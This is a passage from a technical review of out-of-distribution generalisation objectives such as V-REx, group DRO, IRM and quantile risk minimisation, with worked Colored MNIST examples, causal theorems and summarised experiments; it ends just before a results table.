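The shape predictor scores lower than the colour predictor under MM-REx and V-REx only if the penalty is strong enough. The colour predictor's MM-REx value is $0.20(1-\lambda_{\min})+0.10\lambda_{\min}$, or $0.20-0.10\lambda_{\min}$, which exceeds the shape predictor's 0.25 only when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5. The variance of the colour predictor's risks is $0.05^2=0.0025$, so its V-REx value is $0.30+0.0025\beta$, which exceeds the shape predictor's 0.50 only when $\beta>80$.

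At $\beta=80$, the gradient weights for the colour predictor are $1+80\times0.05=5$ in the harder domain and $1-80\times0.05=-3$ in the easier one. Moving from colour to shape raises the risk by 0.05 in the harder domain and 0.15 in the easier one. ERM adds the two increases, so the move raises its objective. With the V-REx weights, the sum is $5\times0.05-3\times0.15=-0.20$, so a small step from colour towards shape lowers the V-REx objective.

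The threshold depends on the loss. With the log loss used in training, the same comparison between an 85% confident colour model and a 75% confident shape model gives a threshold of about 37 instead of 80. Some papers write V-REx with the mean risk instead of the sum, which halves the threshold. The random search by Krueger and colleagues, described below, drew penalty weights between 100 and 1,000,000, so every draw would have been large enough in this idealised problem.

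A real network does not have to choose between the two features. Suppose it follows colour on a share $p$ of the images where colour and shape disagree, and shape on the rest. Its risks are then $0.25-0.05p$ and $0.25-0.15p$, and V-REx becomes

$$0.50-0.20p+0.0025\,\beta p^2$$

For any $\beta$ above 40, the V-REx objective is lowest at $p=40/\beta$, so no finite $\beta$ removes colour completely. At $\beta=80$, the two pure predictors tie at 0.50, while a blend with $p=0.5$ has a lower objective, 0.45, but makes errors on 57.5% of the test domain. At $\beta=1{,}000$, $p$ falls to 4% and the test error to 27.6%, close to the shape predictor's 25%. The MM-REx objective is linear in $p$, so its minimum is at exactly $p=0$ once $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5.

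Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, derived the same pattern for small neural networks. They expanded each objective around the point where the model doesn't use the spurious feature. Near that point, the V-REx penalty grows only as the fourth power of how much of the feature the network has learned. So the penalty can't stop the network from starting to learn the feature, but it limits how much it learns, and some reliance remains at any finite $\beta$. Their experiments with simple bilinear models and ReLU networks showed this gradual decline in reliance. With group DRO, reliance fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

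### When equal risks identify the causes

Why should equal risks point to the right feature in general? A variant of the earlier least-squares example shows the logic. Let $Y=X_1+N_Y$ and $X_2=Y+N_2$, where $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent with mean zero and variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The rule $\hat Y=aX_1+bX_2$ has squared error

$$(a+b-1)^2\sigma_1^2+(b-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2$$

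Suppose the domains differ only in $\sigma_2^2$, the noise in the effect. The last term then varies between domains unless $b=0$, so equal risks rule out any use of $X_2$. Among the remaining rules, the one with the lowest risk has $a=1$, which gives the causal rule $\hat Y=X_1$. This depends on the noise in $Y$ being the same in every domain. If it differs, as in the original version of the example, equal risks can favour the wrong input.

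Krueger and colleagues proved two theorems that generalise this argument. Both concern the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal in all the domains, which is what V-REx looks for as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Both also share three assumptions:

- The inputs include all the direct causes of $Y$.
- The domains come from *interventions* on the inputs, meaning changes to how the inputs arise, while the process that generates $Y$ from its causes stays fixed.
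- $Y$ is equally hard to predict from its causes at every input value.

Theorem 1 covers linear models with Gaussian noise and squared error. If the domains include, for each input, interventions that fix it at three different values, then a predictor with equal risk across the domains has exactly the causal coefficients.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some coefficients are wrong, and let $\alpha_i$ be the error in the coefficient of $X_i$. Choose an input $X_j$ with $\alpha_j\ne0$ that does not influence any other input with a wrong coefficient. An intervention that fixes $X_j$ at the value $x$ gives a prediction error of $\alpha_jx+U$. Here $U$ collects the noise in $Y$ and the contributions of the other wrong coefficients, and its distribution does not depend on $x$. The risk is

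$$\mathbb E[(\alpha_jx+U)^2]=\alpha_j^2x^2+2\alpha_j\mathbb E[U]\,x+\mathbb E[U^2]$$

This is a parabola in $x$, and a parabola takes any given value at most twice, so three different values of $x$ cannot all give the same risk. This contradicts the assumption of equal risks, so every $\alpha_i$ is zero.

The number of domains needed grows only linearly with the number of inputs, but 10 inputs still require 30 interventions, each fixing a single input. Differences between hospitals or between countries do not come from fixing one input at a time.

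**Theorem 2** drops the linearity assumption but requires the risks to be equal under every possible intervention on the inputs. The predictor can be any function that outputs a distribution over labels. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the log loss, which means that only the true distribution minimises the expected loss. Under these conditions, the predictor outputs the true distribution of $Y$ given its causes, $f_Y(x)$, at every input $x$.

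The proof has two steps. First, $f_Y$ has the same risk in every domain, because the process behind $Y$ never changes and all inputs are equally hard. Second, any other predictor $g$ differs from $f_Y$ at some input $x$, so $g$ has a higher risk than $f_Y$ in the domain where an intervention always sets the input to $x$. Therefore $g$ can't be the best predictor among those with equal risks across domains.

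Theorem 2 requires infinitely many domains, so Krueger and colleagues present it only as insight into the principle. It also gives no reason to prefer equal risks to the worst-case objective. The proof shows that $f_Y$ has the same risk in every domain and that every other predictor has a higher risk than $f_Y$ in at least one. Group DRO would therefore also choose $f_Y$ over the same infinite set of domains. The advantage of V-REx over group DRO must come from cases with few domains, as in Theorem 1 or Colored MNIST.

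*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) later proved a result like Theorem 1 without requiring specific interventions. It assumes a linear equation for $Y$ but not for the inputs. The causal predictor must have the same risk in every domain, and no other linear predictor can have a risk that is also equal across domains and as low or lower. The second requirement comes close to assuming the conclusion, but for a given causal model it becomes a set of quadratic equations that one can check, whatever kind of intervention produced the domains.

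Equal risk across domains is a strong requirement for the causal predictor to meet. According to *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026), which studies linear models, it holds only in a special class where the domains differ by shifts added to the variables. In a simulation from this class with two domains, increasing the penalty on the difference in risk moved the estimated coefficients towards their true values of 1 and 0.

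### Standard deviation and quantiles

The penalty weight $\beta$ has no obvious scale, since it multiplies a squared risk. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, proposed penalising the standard deviation $s$ of the risks instead:

$$R_{\text{RVP}}(\theta)=\bar R(\theta)+\lambda\,s(\theta),\qquad s=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)}$$

They showed that this objective also equals the largest weighted sum of the risks when the weights add up to 1, may be negative, and must stay within a certain distance of equal weights. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets that distance.

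Xie and colleagues describe Risk Variance Penalization (RVP) as equivalent to MM-REx. With two domains, the objectives are identical when $\lambda=1-2\lambda_{\min}$, because the gap between the larger risk and the mean equals the standard deviation. With more domains, the matching $\lambda$ depends on the model's risks. For example, risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 and risks of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 both have a standard deviation of about 0.14. But the highest risk is 0.2 above the mean in the first case and 0.1 above it in the second, so no single $\lambda$ reproduces MM-REx for both.

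On Colored MNIST, RVP prefers shape to colour when $0.15+0.05\lambda>0.25$, or $\lambda>2$. Above that value it removes colour completely, as MM-REx does, because the standard deviation of the blended predictor's risks is proportional to $p$, while their variance is proportional to $p^2$. As the risks come closer together, the V-REx penalty shrinks faster than the gain from using a little colour, but the RVP penalty does not.

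Xie and colleagues suggest choosing $\lambda$ from a confidence level, for example $1.96/\sqrt m$ with $m$ training domains. If there are many training domains, sampled at random from all possible domains, the objective then exceeds the model's true average risk over all domains with probability about 97.5%. This rule controls the error in estimating an average, but it can set the penalty too low to remove a spurious feature. For the two training domains of Colored MNIST, it gives $\lambda=1.39$, at which RVP would choose colour.

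The quantile objective of Eastwood and colleagues has a more direct interpretation. They treat domains as random draws, so that each model $f$ has a distribution of risks across domains. Then they minimise a high quantile of that distribution:

$$\min_f\ F_f^{-1}(\alpha),\qquad F_f^{-1}(\alpha)=\inf\{t:\Pr(R_e(f)\le t)\ge\alpha\}$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, for example, the aim is the lowest level $t$ that the model's risk stays below in 90% of domains. With $\alpha=1$ it is the worst case over all possible domains. A few training risks do not determine the distribution, so one has to assume a shape for it. For a normal distribution, the objective is

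$$\hat\mu_f+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma_f$$

where $\hat\mu_f$ and $\hat\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of the training risks and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is RVP with $\lambda=\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, except that Eastwood and colleagues divide by $m-1$ in the variance where Xie and colleagues divide by $m$. On Colored MNIST, the objective switches from colour to shape at $\alpha\approx0.92$.

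For a fixed model, the V-REx penalty weight that matches a given $\alpha$ is $\beta=m\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)/\hat\sigma_f$. As the risks even out, $\hat\sigma_f$ shrinks and the same $\alpha$ corresponds to a larger $\beta$, which helps explain why a good value of $\beta$ is hard to guess in advance.

Eastwood and colleagues usually replace the normal distribution with a smoothed distribution of the observed risks. Smoothing gives some probability to risks above the largest one seen in training. Without it, the highest quantile would be the largest training risk and the method would reduce to group DRO. They tested the method on the linear example above, with $\sigma_1^2=1$, $\sigma_Y^2=2$ and a random $\sigma_2$ for each of 1,000 domains. As $\alpha$ approached 1, the coefficients approached the causal values of 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$.

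### Invariant risk minimisation

The main alternative to V-REx is invariant risk minimisation (*IRM*), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced together with Colored MNIST. IRM compares the best predictions in each domain instead of the risks. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It then looks for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain.

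Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every domain at each step. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by $w=1$ and penalises any domain where a different multiplier would lower the risk:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_eR_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\rVert^2$$

Suppose a Colored MNIST model uses colour and is 85% confident in each prediction. Lower confidence would reduce its loss in the domain where colour is right 80% of the time, and higher confidence would reduce its loss in the domain where colour is right 90% of the time. Both domains add to the penalty, and no single level of confidence minimises the loss in both. A model that uses shape and is 75% confident has no penalty in either domain.

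Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, for linear models, invariance across a limited number of sufficiently different domains implies invariance across all domains. With $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$ (roughly, one that keeps $r$ independent features), this requires at least $d-r+d/r$ domains. For 10 inputs and rank 5, that is 7 domains.

IRM allows risks to differ between domains, so it can keep a feature whose link to the label is stable even if some domains are noisier than others. V-REx penalises differences in risk whether they come from noise or poor fit. But unlike IRM, it can address *covariate shift*, a change in how often different inputs occur while the link between input and label stays the same.

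Krueger and colleagues illustrate this advantage with a model that must trade off its performance on two types of input. Suppose a setting $p$ between 0 and 1 gives a loss of $1-p$ on type A and $3p$ on type B, and that type B makes up 40% of one training domain and 60% of the other. ERM and group DRO both give $p=0$, which is perfect on type B. The training risks are then 0.6 and 0.4, but the risk rises to 1 in a domain that contains only type A. Equal risks require $1-p=3p$, so $p=0.25$. The risk is then 0.75 for any mix of the two types, which is lower than 1 but higher than either training risk at $p=0$.

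### The original Colored MNIST experiments

Krueger and colleagues tested their objectives on Colored MNIST with the network and settings of Arjovsky and colleagues, replacing only the IRM penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
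| Group DRO over domains | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| ERM on grey-scale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

The ranking of the methods matches the hand calculation. ERM and group DRO have high training accuracy but fail at test time, as they would if they relied on colour. The other three methods come within seven points of a model given no colour information. V-REx beats IRM by 1.8 points, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because IRM's results have a spread of 2.5 points over ten runs.

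However, researchers tuned the settings behind these results on the test domain, which Krueger and colleagues acknowledge by striking the results through in their table. The results show that the penalties can lead a network to use shape, but not that someone without access to the test domain would have found the right settings. In a later comparison, Eastwood and colleagues started each method from a network briefly trained with ERM and tried five penalty weights. V-REx reached 71.6% and group DRO 29.0%, compared with 72.1% for the grey-scale model.

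Xie and colleagues tested the methods on nine versions of the task, in which colour disagreed with the label on 10% to 90% of the images, in steps of 10 percentage points. Networks trained on two of these versions with V-REx, RVP or IRM did well across the range, while those trained with ERM or group DRO did not. To check that the gains came from digit shape, they repeated the training with labels flipped half the time, so that shape carried no information, and the advantage disappeared. They too reported the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so their comparison has the same weakness.

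Another of their experiments shows that equal risks alone are not enough. They trained a network to reach the same preset loss in both domains, without rewarding a low loss. The network ignored digit shape. At one point it predicted the label that matched the colour, and 100 epochs (passes through the data) later it predicted the opposite. Many predictors have equal risks, so V-REx also needs the sum of risks in its objective to pick a useful one.

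To compare V-REx with IRM under covariate shift, Krueger and colleagues built three variants of Colored MNIST. The link between colour and label varied between the training domains as before, but now the domains also differed in one of the following:

- **Class:** the share of images showing the digits 0 to 4.
- **Digit:** the share showing 1, 2, 6 or 7, after removing all images of 0 and 5.
- **Colour:** the share of each colour that appears in one of two shades.

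A parameter $p$ controlled the size of the difference. At 0.5 there was no difference, and at 0 the two domains had no such inputs in common. V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM in all three variants, averaged over three runs per setting.

Those runs used the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for the original task, which might have put IRM at a disadvantage. Krueger and colleagues therefore tried 340 random combinations of settings for each value of $p$, varying the network size, learning rate, training length, and the strength and timing of the penalty. When the domains differed strongly, no combination beat chance on the test domain with IRM. With V-REx, 4.4% did in the class variant at $p=0.1$, 23.7% in the digit variant at $p=0.1$ and 2.0% in the colour variant at $p=0.2$.

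The comparison favours V-REx, but between 76% and 98% of the combinations failed to do better than random guessing. Random settings include many poor ones, so this failure rate is a poor guide to how a carefully tuned model would perform, though it does show how much V-REx depends on tuning.

The timing of the penalty was especially important. On the original task, Krueger and colleagues got the best results by training with little penalty for about 100 epochs and then raising it sharply. If they raised it earlier, before the network had learned useful features, the penalty drove the network towards a constant prediction, which has equal risks in both domains. If they raised it much later, the network had already memorised the training images, so the risks in both domains were close to zero and the penalty had almost no effect. They suggest raising the penalty when the network starts to overfit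 the training domains, which requires no test data. However, they derived this rule from Colored MNIST runs and did not try it on another task.

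## When do these objectives keep a spurious feature even if optimised well?

A model that relies on a spurious feature can have the lowest value of the V-REx or group DRO objective, so even exact minimisation can produce one. This can happen when some domains are noisier than others, there are too few domains, the model fits every training example, or the penalty weight is finite.

### Domains with unequal noise

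In the linear example where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, requiring equal risks across domains rules out the spurious input $X_2$ if only the noise in $X_2$ differs between domains. Krueger and colleagues also worked out the case where only $\sigma_Y^2$, the variance of the label noise, differs. The squared error of the rule $\hat Y=aX_1+bX_2$ contains the term $(b-1)^2\sigma_Y^2$, so the risks are equal only if $b=1$, and the risk is then lowest at $a=0$. V-REx with a very large penalty weight therefore predicts $Y$ from its effect $X_2$ alone. The original version of the example, where the variance of $X_1$ changes along with $\sigma_Y^2$, gives the same result. ERM puts a weight of 0.938 on $X_2$ there, so the penalty slightly increases the reliance on $X_2$ by raising its weight to 1.

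Krueger and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with several causes and effects. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights over seven trials, for the simplest version of the task:

| Noise that differs between domains | Weights | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects | On causes | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| In the effects | On effects | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| In the label | On causes | 0.005 | 0.039 |
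| In the label | On effects | 0.10 | 19.2 |

The error of 19.2 may be so large because predicting $Y$ from one of its effects means dividing by the strength of that effect. If $X_2=wY$ plus noise, equal risks require a weight of $1/w$ on $X_2$, which is large when $w$ is small.

Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for differences in difficulty between domains by subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each domain's risk. This did not solve the problem, and it raised the error on the causal weights from 0.001 to 0.816 in a task that REx had handled well. The variance of $Y$ is a poor measure of difficulty because it includes the part that the causes explain. In the original linear example, that variance is $2\sigma^2$ and the causal rule's risk is $\sigma^2$, so the corrected risk is $-\sigma^2$, which still differs between the domains (−10 and −20). The best rules with equal corrected risks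 have $b=0$ but $a=0$ or $a=2$, so they drop the spurious input but give the causal input the wrong weight.

Unequal noise also makes V-REx keep a spurious feature in classification. Suppose Colored MNIST flipped 20% of the labels in the first training domain and 30% in the second, instead of 25% in both. Colour would still be wrong on 20% and 10% of the images, respectively. Shape now does worse in the second domain and colour does worse in the first, so a model can even out its risks by combining them. If it follows shape on half of the images where the two disagree and colour on the other half, its error is 20% in both domains. V-REx therefore converges to this mixture as the penalty weight grows. The mixture misclassifies 57.5% of the images in the usual test domain, as does the half-and-half blend in the previous section.

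Group DRO has a different problem with noise, which appears even without a spurious feature. Suppose a model must predict the same number $c$ for every example. The labels have mean 0 and variance 1 in domain A, and mean 1 and variance 4 in domain B. The model's expected squared error is then $c^2+1$ in A and $(1-c)^2+4$ in B.

| Objective | Chosen $c$ | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|
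| ERM, domains of equal size | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| V-REx, $\beta\to\infty$ | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Group DRO fits only the noisy domain, B, because B remains the worst domain even when the model predicts its mean exactly. V-REx can equalise the risks only by making A's predictions worse, because no choice of $c$ brings B's error below 4. The resulting model has higher error than group DRO's in both domains.

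One remedy is to replace the risk in the worst-case objective with the *regret*. Agarwal and Zhang introduced it to distributionally robust optimisation in 2022, and Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, apply it to random forests. The regret is the model's risk in a domain minus the lowest risk that any model in the class could achieve there:

$$\text{Regret}_e(f)=R_e(f)-\inf_{g}R_e(g)$$

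With squared error and a model class that contains each domain's best predictor, the noise cancels and the regret equals the mean squared distance between $f$ and that predictor. In the example above, the regrets are $c^2$ and $(1-c)^2$, so the optimum is $c=0.5$ however noisy B is. Oren and colleagues' adjustment for difficult topics, described earlier, uses the same idea.

Minimising the largest regret also keeps group DRO's guarantee for mixtures of the training domains. The model's risk on a mixture is the average of its risks on the domains. The best achievable risk on the mixture is at least the average of the best achievable risks on the individual domains, since one model has to serve them all. The regret on a mixture therefore can't exceed the largest regret on a single domain. Freni and colleagues also show that when the inputs have the same distribution in every domain, the guarantee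 for regret extends to new domains whose best predictor is a weighted average of the training domains' best predictors, whatever their noise. For squared error, this broader guarantee can fail if the noise differs between domains.

However, minimising the largest regret does not remove spurious features. In the original linear example, the best predictor within each domain relies heavily on $X_2$, so the causal rule has large regrets of 9.1 and 19.0. Minimising the largest regret gives a weight of 0.934 on $X_2$, compared with 0.952 for ordinary group DRO and 0.938 for ERM. This objective also requires estimating the lowest achievable risk in every domain, which may be hard for small domains.

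### Too few domains

With two training domains, V-REx requires only that the model's risk be equal in both. A model with several spurious features available can often meet this condition by weighting them so that their effects on the difference in risk cancel out.

Suppose the images in Colored MNIST also have a texture linked to the label. In the first domain, colour is wrong on 20% of the images and texture on 10%, and these rates swap in the second. A rule that follows colour or texture with equal probability on each image has an error of 15% in both domains, compared with 25% for shape. Its V-REx penalty is zero, so it has a lower V-REx objective than shape at every penalty weight. Its IRM penalty is also zero, because the best confidence level is 85% in both domains. If both links reverse at test time, so that colour and texture are each wrong on 90% of the images, the rule is wrong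 on 90% too.

A third domain can make the rule's risks unequal. If colour and texture are both wrong on 20% of the images there, the rule's error is 20% in that domain and 15% in the other two. Among all rules that pick at random between colour, texture and shape, only the one that always uses shape then has equal risks in all three domains.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version of this for IRM. In their model the features are Gaussian. The invariant features have a mean of $y\mu_c$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, and a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$. The $d_e$ spurious features have a mean of $y\mu_e$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, both of which may depend on the domain. Suppose the number of training domains is at most $d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent. Then some predictor satisfies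 IRM's constraint exactly while using only spurious features. For equally common labels, it also has a lower error than the best invariant predictor in every domain where

$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $\tilde\mu$ is a number that comes from the construction of the predictor. The construction uses a unit vector $p$ with $p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ in every training domain, which exists because there are at least as many spurious features as domains. A given feature value along $p$ provides the same evidence about the label in every domain, so a single classifier is optimal in all of them. Its error depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$, which is higher than for the invariant features when the inequality holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the condition is more likely to hold when there are far fewer domains than spurious features.

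If $\sigma_e$ is the same in all the training domains, this predictor has equal risks as well as a shared optimal classifier, so the same result holds for V-REx. If $\sigma_e$ differs, the risks differ too, and V-REx penalises the predictor although IRM does not. This protects only partly against spurious features, because a different direction, with $p\cdot\mu_e$ proportional to $\sigma_e$, then gives equal error rates across the domains.

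Photographs contain many features that could be spurious, so requiring more domains than spurious features looks demanding. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly call one of their own theorems pessimistic, because the number of domains it requires grows with the number of parameters in the representation. They reported that two domains were often enough in their experiments, and suggested that only the causal features in those problems could satisfy the constraint in both domains. But they could not prove a guarantee for nonlinear models.

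IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, has a further weakness that more domains do not always cure. Wang and colleagues cite *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* by Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) for the limits of practical IRM objectives. On Colored MNIST with 10% label noise instead of 25%, labels coded as $\pm1$ and squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when $\mathbb E_e[f^2]=\mathbb E_e[fY]$ in every domain. Consider a model whose output takes its sign from shape and has size $u$ when shape and colour agree and $v$ when they disagree. The shape predictor, $u=v=0.8$, satisfies the condition. A predictor that depends on colour, $u=0.956$, $v=0.294$, also satisfies it for every possible strength of the link between colour and label.

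| Predictor | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 10% | Loss, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| $u=0.956$, $v=0.294$ | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

IRMv1 chooses the second predictor, because that predictor has no penalty and a lower training loss. V-REx avoids this failure because the second predictor's losses differ between the two training domains. Among predictors of this form with equal losses in both domains, the shape predictor has the lowest loss.

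### Models that fit every training example

A model that fits all its training data has a risk close to zero in every domain, which leaves little variance for V-REx to penalise and little worst-case risk for group DRO to reduce. Krueger and colleagues found that training with plain ERM for long enough on Colored MNIST made both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties very small, although neither was part of the loss. ERM shrinks these penalties by memorising the data, so a small penalty doesn't show whether the model uses colour or shape.

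This leaves open whether a better method could fit all the training data and still avoid the spurious feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in some settings none can. They study linear classifiers with $d$ inputs and two training domains of $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples, $N$ in total. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$x\mid y\ \sim\ \mathcal N\!\left(y\mu_c+y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2I\right)$$

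The vector $\mu_c$ is the invariant signal. The spurious signal $\mu_s$ is perpendicular to $\mu_c$, and each domain has a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1 that sets the spurious signal's strength and sign. A classifier's *robust error* is its highest error for any $\theta$ in that range.

A classifier $w$ separates the data with *normalised margin* $\gamma$ if every training example satisfies $y\,(w\cdot x)/\lVert w\rVert>\gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2d}$. Every example is then on the correct side of the decision boundary and more than $\gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2d}$ away from it.

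**The theorem.** Take any $N_1,N_2>65$, any margin $0<\gamma\le 1/(4\sqrt N)$ and any target error $\varepsilon>0$. Let $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2>-N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$. Then there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of inputs $d>N$ for which each of the following holds with probability at least 99%:

- A two-stage algorithm, described below, finds a classifier with robust error below $\varepsilon$.
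- The average of $y_ix_i$ over the training examples separates the data with normalised margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
- If the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, any classifier learned from the data that separates it with margin $\gamma$ has robust error of at least 50%.

The last part covers every learning method, including V-REx and group DRO, provided that it separates the training data with this margin. The proof starts from the error in a domain with parameter $\theta$, which is

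$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c+\theta\,w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$, some $\theta$ between −1 and 0 makes the numerator zero, and the error there is 50%.

It remains to show that a separating classifier relies this much on $\mu_s$. With very many inputs and random signal directions, any part of $w$ that is not a combination of the training examples has almost no effect on predictions. So one can write $w=\sum_i\beta_iy_ix_i$. In high dimensions, the main way to classify example $i$ correctly with a margin is to give it a large enough $\beta_i$. But every example from the first domain contains $\mu_s$ along with its own noise, so memorising those examples also adds the spurious signal to $w$. The ratio of $w\cdot\mu_s$ to $w\cdot\mu_c$ is at least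 of the order of

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{N_2}}$$

In this setting, an invariant classifier, $w=\mu_c$, fits all the training data, but no method can reliably pick it out from the other classifiers that fit equally well.

The theorem shows that bad settings exist, and some of its conditions are restrictive. The spurious signal generally has to be stronger than the invariant one. The two can be of similar strength if $N_2\le N_1^2\gamma^2/288$, but the first domain then needs over 4,600 times as many examples as the second, even at the largest margin the theorem allows. Constants in proofs like this are usually far from tight. The result also covers only linear classifiers, and Wald and colleagues leave the nonlinear case to future work.

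Their simulations show the effect with much less extreme numbers, using 800 examples in one domain and 100 in the other. With few inputs, V-REx, group DRO, IRMv1 and two other methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. Beyond roughly 100 inputs, all five began to fit the training data perfectly, and their robust accuracy approached ERM's as the number of inputs grew. Results are averaged over 15 seeds.

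The two-stage algorithm avoids the problem by fitting the data and enforcing invariance in separate steps. It trains one classifier per domain on half of the data, then uses the other half to choose how to combine their two outputs, subject to an invariance constraint. The second stage can't memorise anything because it chooses only two numbers. In the simulations, Wald and colleagues used the V-REx penalty for this stage, and the combined classifier remained robust as the number of inputs grew. The V-REx penalty therefore still works in this setting, as long as the penalised model cannot fit every example.

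They found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, where they trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network and penalised the difference in false negative rates between the two backgrounds. The penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit the training set perfectly. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

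### Finite penalty weights

The expansion by Wang and colleagues from the previous section explains why a model trained with V-REx still relies somewhat on a spurious feature at any finite $\beta$. They took the method from Landau's theory of phase transitions.

Their basic model multiplies the feature by two weights, $w$ and $v$, like a network with two linear layers. The prediction is $bX$ with $b=wv$. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk in domain $e$ is

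$$R_e=L_e-c_eb+\tfrac12q_eb^2,\qquad c_e=\mathbb E_e[XY],\quad q_e=\mathbb E_e[X^2]$$

where $L_e$, the *null risk*, is the risk of always predicting zero. Training also includes weight decay, $\frac\mu2(w^2+v^2)$, which for a given $b$ is smallest at $\mu|b|$.

Suppose the null risks are equal and $q_e=q$ in every domain. The variance of the risks is then $\mathrm{Var}(c_e)\,b^2$. Near $b=0$, the gain from using the feature is proportional to $b$ and the penalty only to $b^2$, so a little use of the feature always pays if the link is strong enough to overcome weight decay. With V-REx written in terms of the mean risk $\bar R$, and $\bar c$ for the positive mean of the $c_e$, the minimum is at

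$$b^*=\frac{\max(\bar c-\mu,\,0)}{q+2\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(c_e)}$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ appears only in the denominator, so $b^*$ shrinks towards zero as $\beta$ grows, without reaching it. For two domains with $c_e=0.3$ and $0.7$, $q=1$ and $\mu=0.2$, ERM gives $b=0.30$, while V-REx gives 0.17 at $\beta=10$ and 0.03 at $\beta=100$.

Some other penalties can remove the feature completely, such as a penalty on differences between domains in the mean of the hidden feature $wX$. This penalty acts only on $w$, and after $w$ and $v$ adjust to each other, its effect is proportional to $|b|$, like that of weight decay. If it adds $\frac\lambda2w^2$ to the loss in this example, the feature disappears once $\lambda$ reaches 1.05.

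Group DRO replaces the averages with weighted averages that favour the worst domain. The domain with $c_e=0.3$ always benefits less from the feature, so it is the worst one and eventually gets all the weight, which gives $b=(0.3-0.2)/1=0.10$. This is a third of ERM's value, but the objective cannot push it lower because even the worst training domain benefits from the feature. V-REx brings $b$ below 0.10 once $\beta$ exceeds 25.

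The prediction for V-REx depends on equal null risks. If they differ, the variance gains a term $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L_e,c_e)\,b$, which can have either sign. Suppose the null risks in the example are 0.5 in the first domain and 0.7 in the second, where the feature is more useful. Using the feature then helps to even out the risks, and as $\beta$ grows, $b$ rises towards 0.5, above ERM's 0.30. This is the problem of unequal noise again. If the null risks are swapped, the extra term penalises positive $b$. V-REx then ignores the feature for $\beta$ between 7.5 and 17.5, and uses it with the wrong sign for larger $\beta$.

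Wang and colleagues first checked the theory on the two-weight model. Their expansion closely predicted a V-REx model's reliance on the spurious feature, without being fitted to the training results. They then trained models on four domains of data with one stable feature, one spurious feature and four noise features, and reversed the link between the spurious feature and the label at test time. Over five seeds, reliance on the spurious feature declined gradually under V-REx and plateaued under group DRO, as described earlier. Both patterns held in ReLU networks with one, two and three hidden layers, although the penalty weights at which reliance fell depended on the network.

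Their MNIST experiment is closer to a realistic task. It uses the digit task and 25% label noise of Colored MNIST, but the spurious feature is a bright patch in the corner of the image. The patch's correlation with the label is between 0.66 and 0.74 in the four training domains and −0.70 at test time. Because the training correlations are so similar, V-REx needs a very large penalty weight to have much effect.

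In one version of the experiment, all four domains contain the same digit images with the same flipped labels, so they differ only in the patch. In the other, each domain has its own images, matched so that the domains closely resemble each other. The table shows how strongly the output responds to the patch, as a share of ERM's response, and the AUC on the test domains. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A model that classified digit shapes perfectly would get 0.75 here because of the flipped labels. The ± values are standard errors over five seeds.

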